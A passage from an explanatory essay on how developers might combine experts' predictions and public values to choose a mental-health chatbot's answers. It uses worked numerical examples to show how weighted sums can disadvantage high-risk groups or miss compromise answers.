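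Absolute limits work better for a chatbot's actions than for their consequences. A chatbot can follow the rule "Never lie to the user", but it can't follow "Never give an answer that leads to a death", because any answer to a desperate person carries some risk. A limit on consequences therefore needs a maximum probability, and experts have to judge whether an answer is below it, which raises all the problems of evidence thresholds.

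Rights raise a related difficulty, because the formula takes no account of who gains and who loses. Suppose one policy for the chatbot improves the chance of recovery by 3 points for each of 100 women. Another improves it by 5 points for 90 of them but reduces it by 10 points for the 10 who have attempted suicide before. The average gain under the second policy is

(90 × 5 − 10 × 10) / 100 = 3.5 points

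so it wins, at the expense of the women in most danger. The public could prevent this by requiring that no identifiable group end up worse off, or the chatbot could ask about earlier attempts and answer accordingly.

Consulting the public does not automatically protect such groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that choosing principles by public vote involves a kind of majority rule. Both Anthropic's experiment and the mental-health trial guarded against this by requiring support across several groups, but that protects only the groups that researchers measure. Konya and colleagues checked support by age, religion, income and six other characteristics, but not by history of depression.

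A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a fourth answer gives the woman the experts' estimates, explains how to stop safely and offers to help her prepare for a doctor's appointment. Experts expect it to raise the chance of protecting her health by 0.08 and of respecting her choice by 0.07. Unlike the cautious and supportive answers, it lowers neither chance. Yet no pair of weights would give it the highest score. If the two weights add up to 1, it always scores between 0.07 and 0.08, while the better of the cautious and supportive answers always scores at least 0.083.

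A rule that judged each answer by its result on its weaker objective would select the compromise, because its +0.07 is better than the others' −0.05 and −0.02. Many people would probably want a chatbot to behave that way, but others would think it wrong to give up so much protection for her health. Choosing the formula is therefore another value judgement, which developers have so far made themselves.

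The developer could avoid the formula in some cases by showing citizens the experts' estimates for each answer and asking which answer the chatbot should give. The citizens would give an overall verdict, as Dewey's and Kitcher's citizens do, but they would all start from the same predictions. The developer couldn't do this for millions of conversations, but could do it for a few hundred and then check whether the formula picks the answers the citizens chose.
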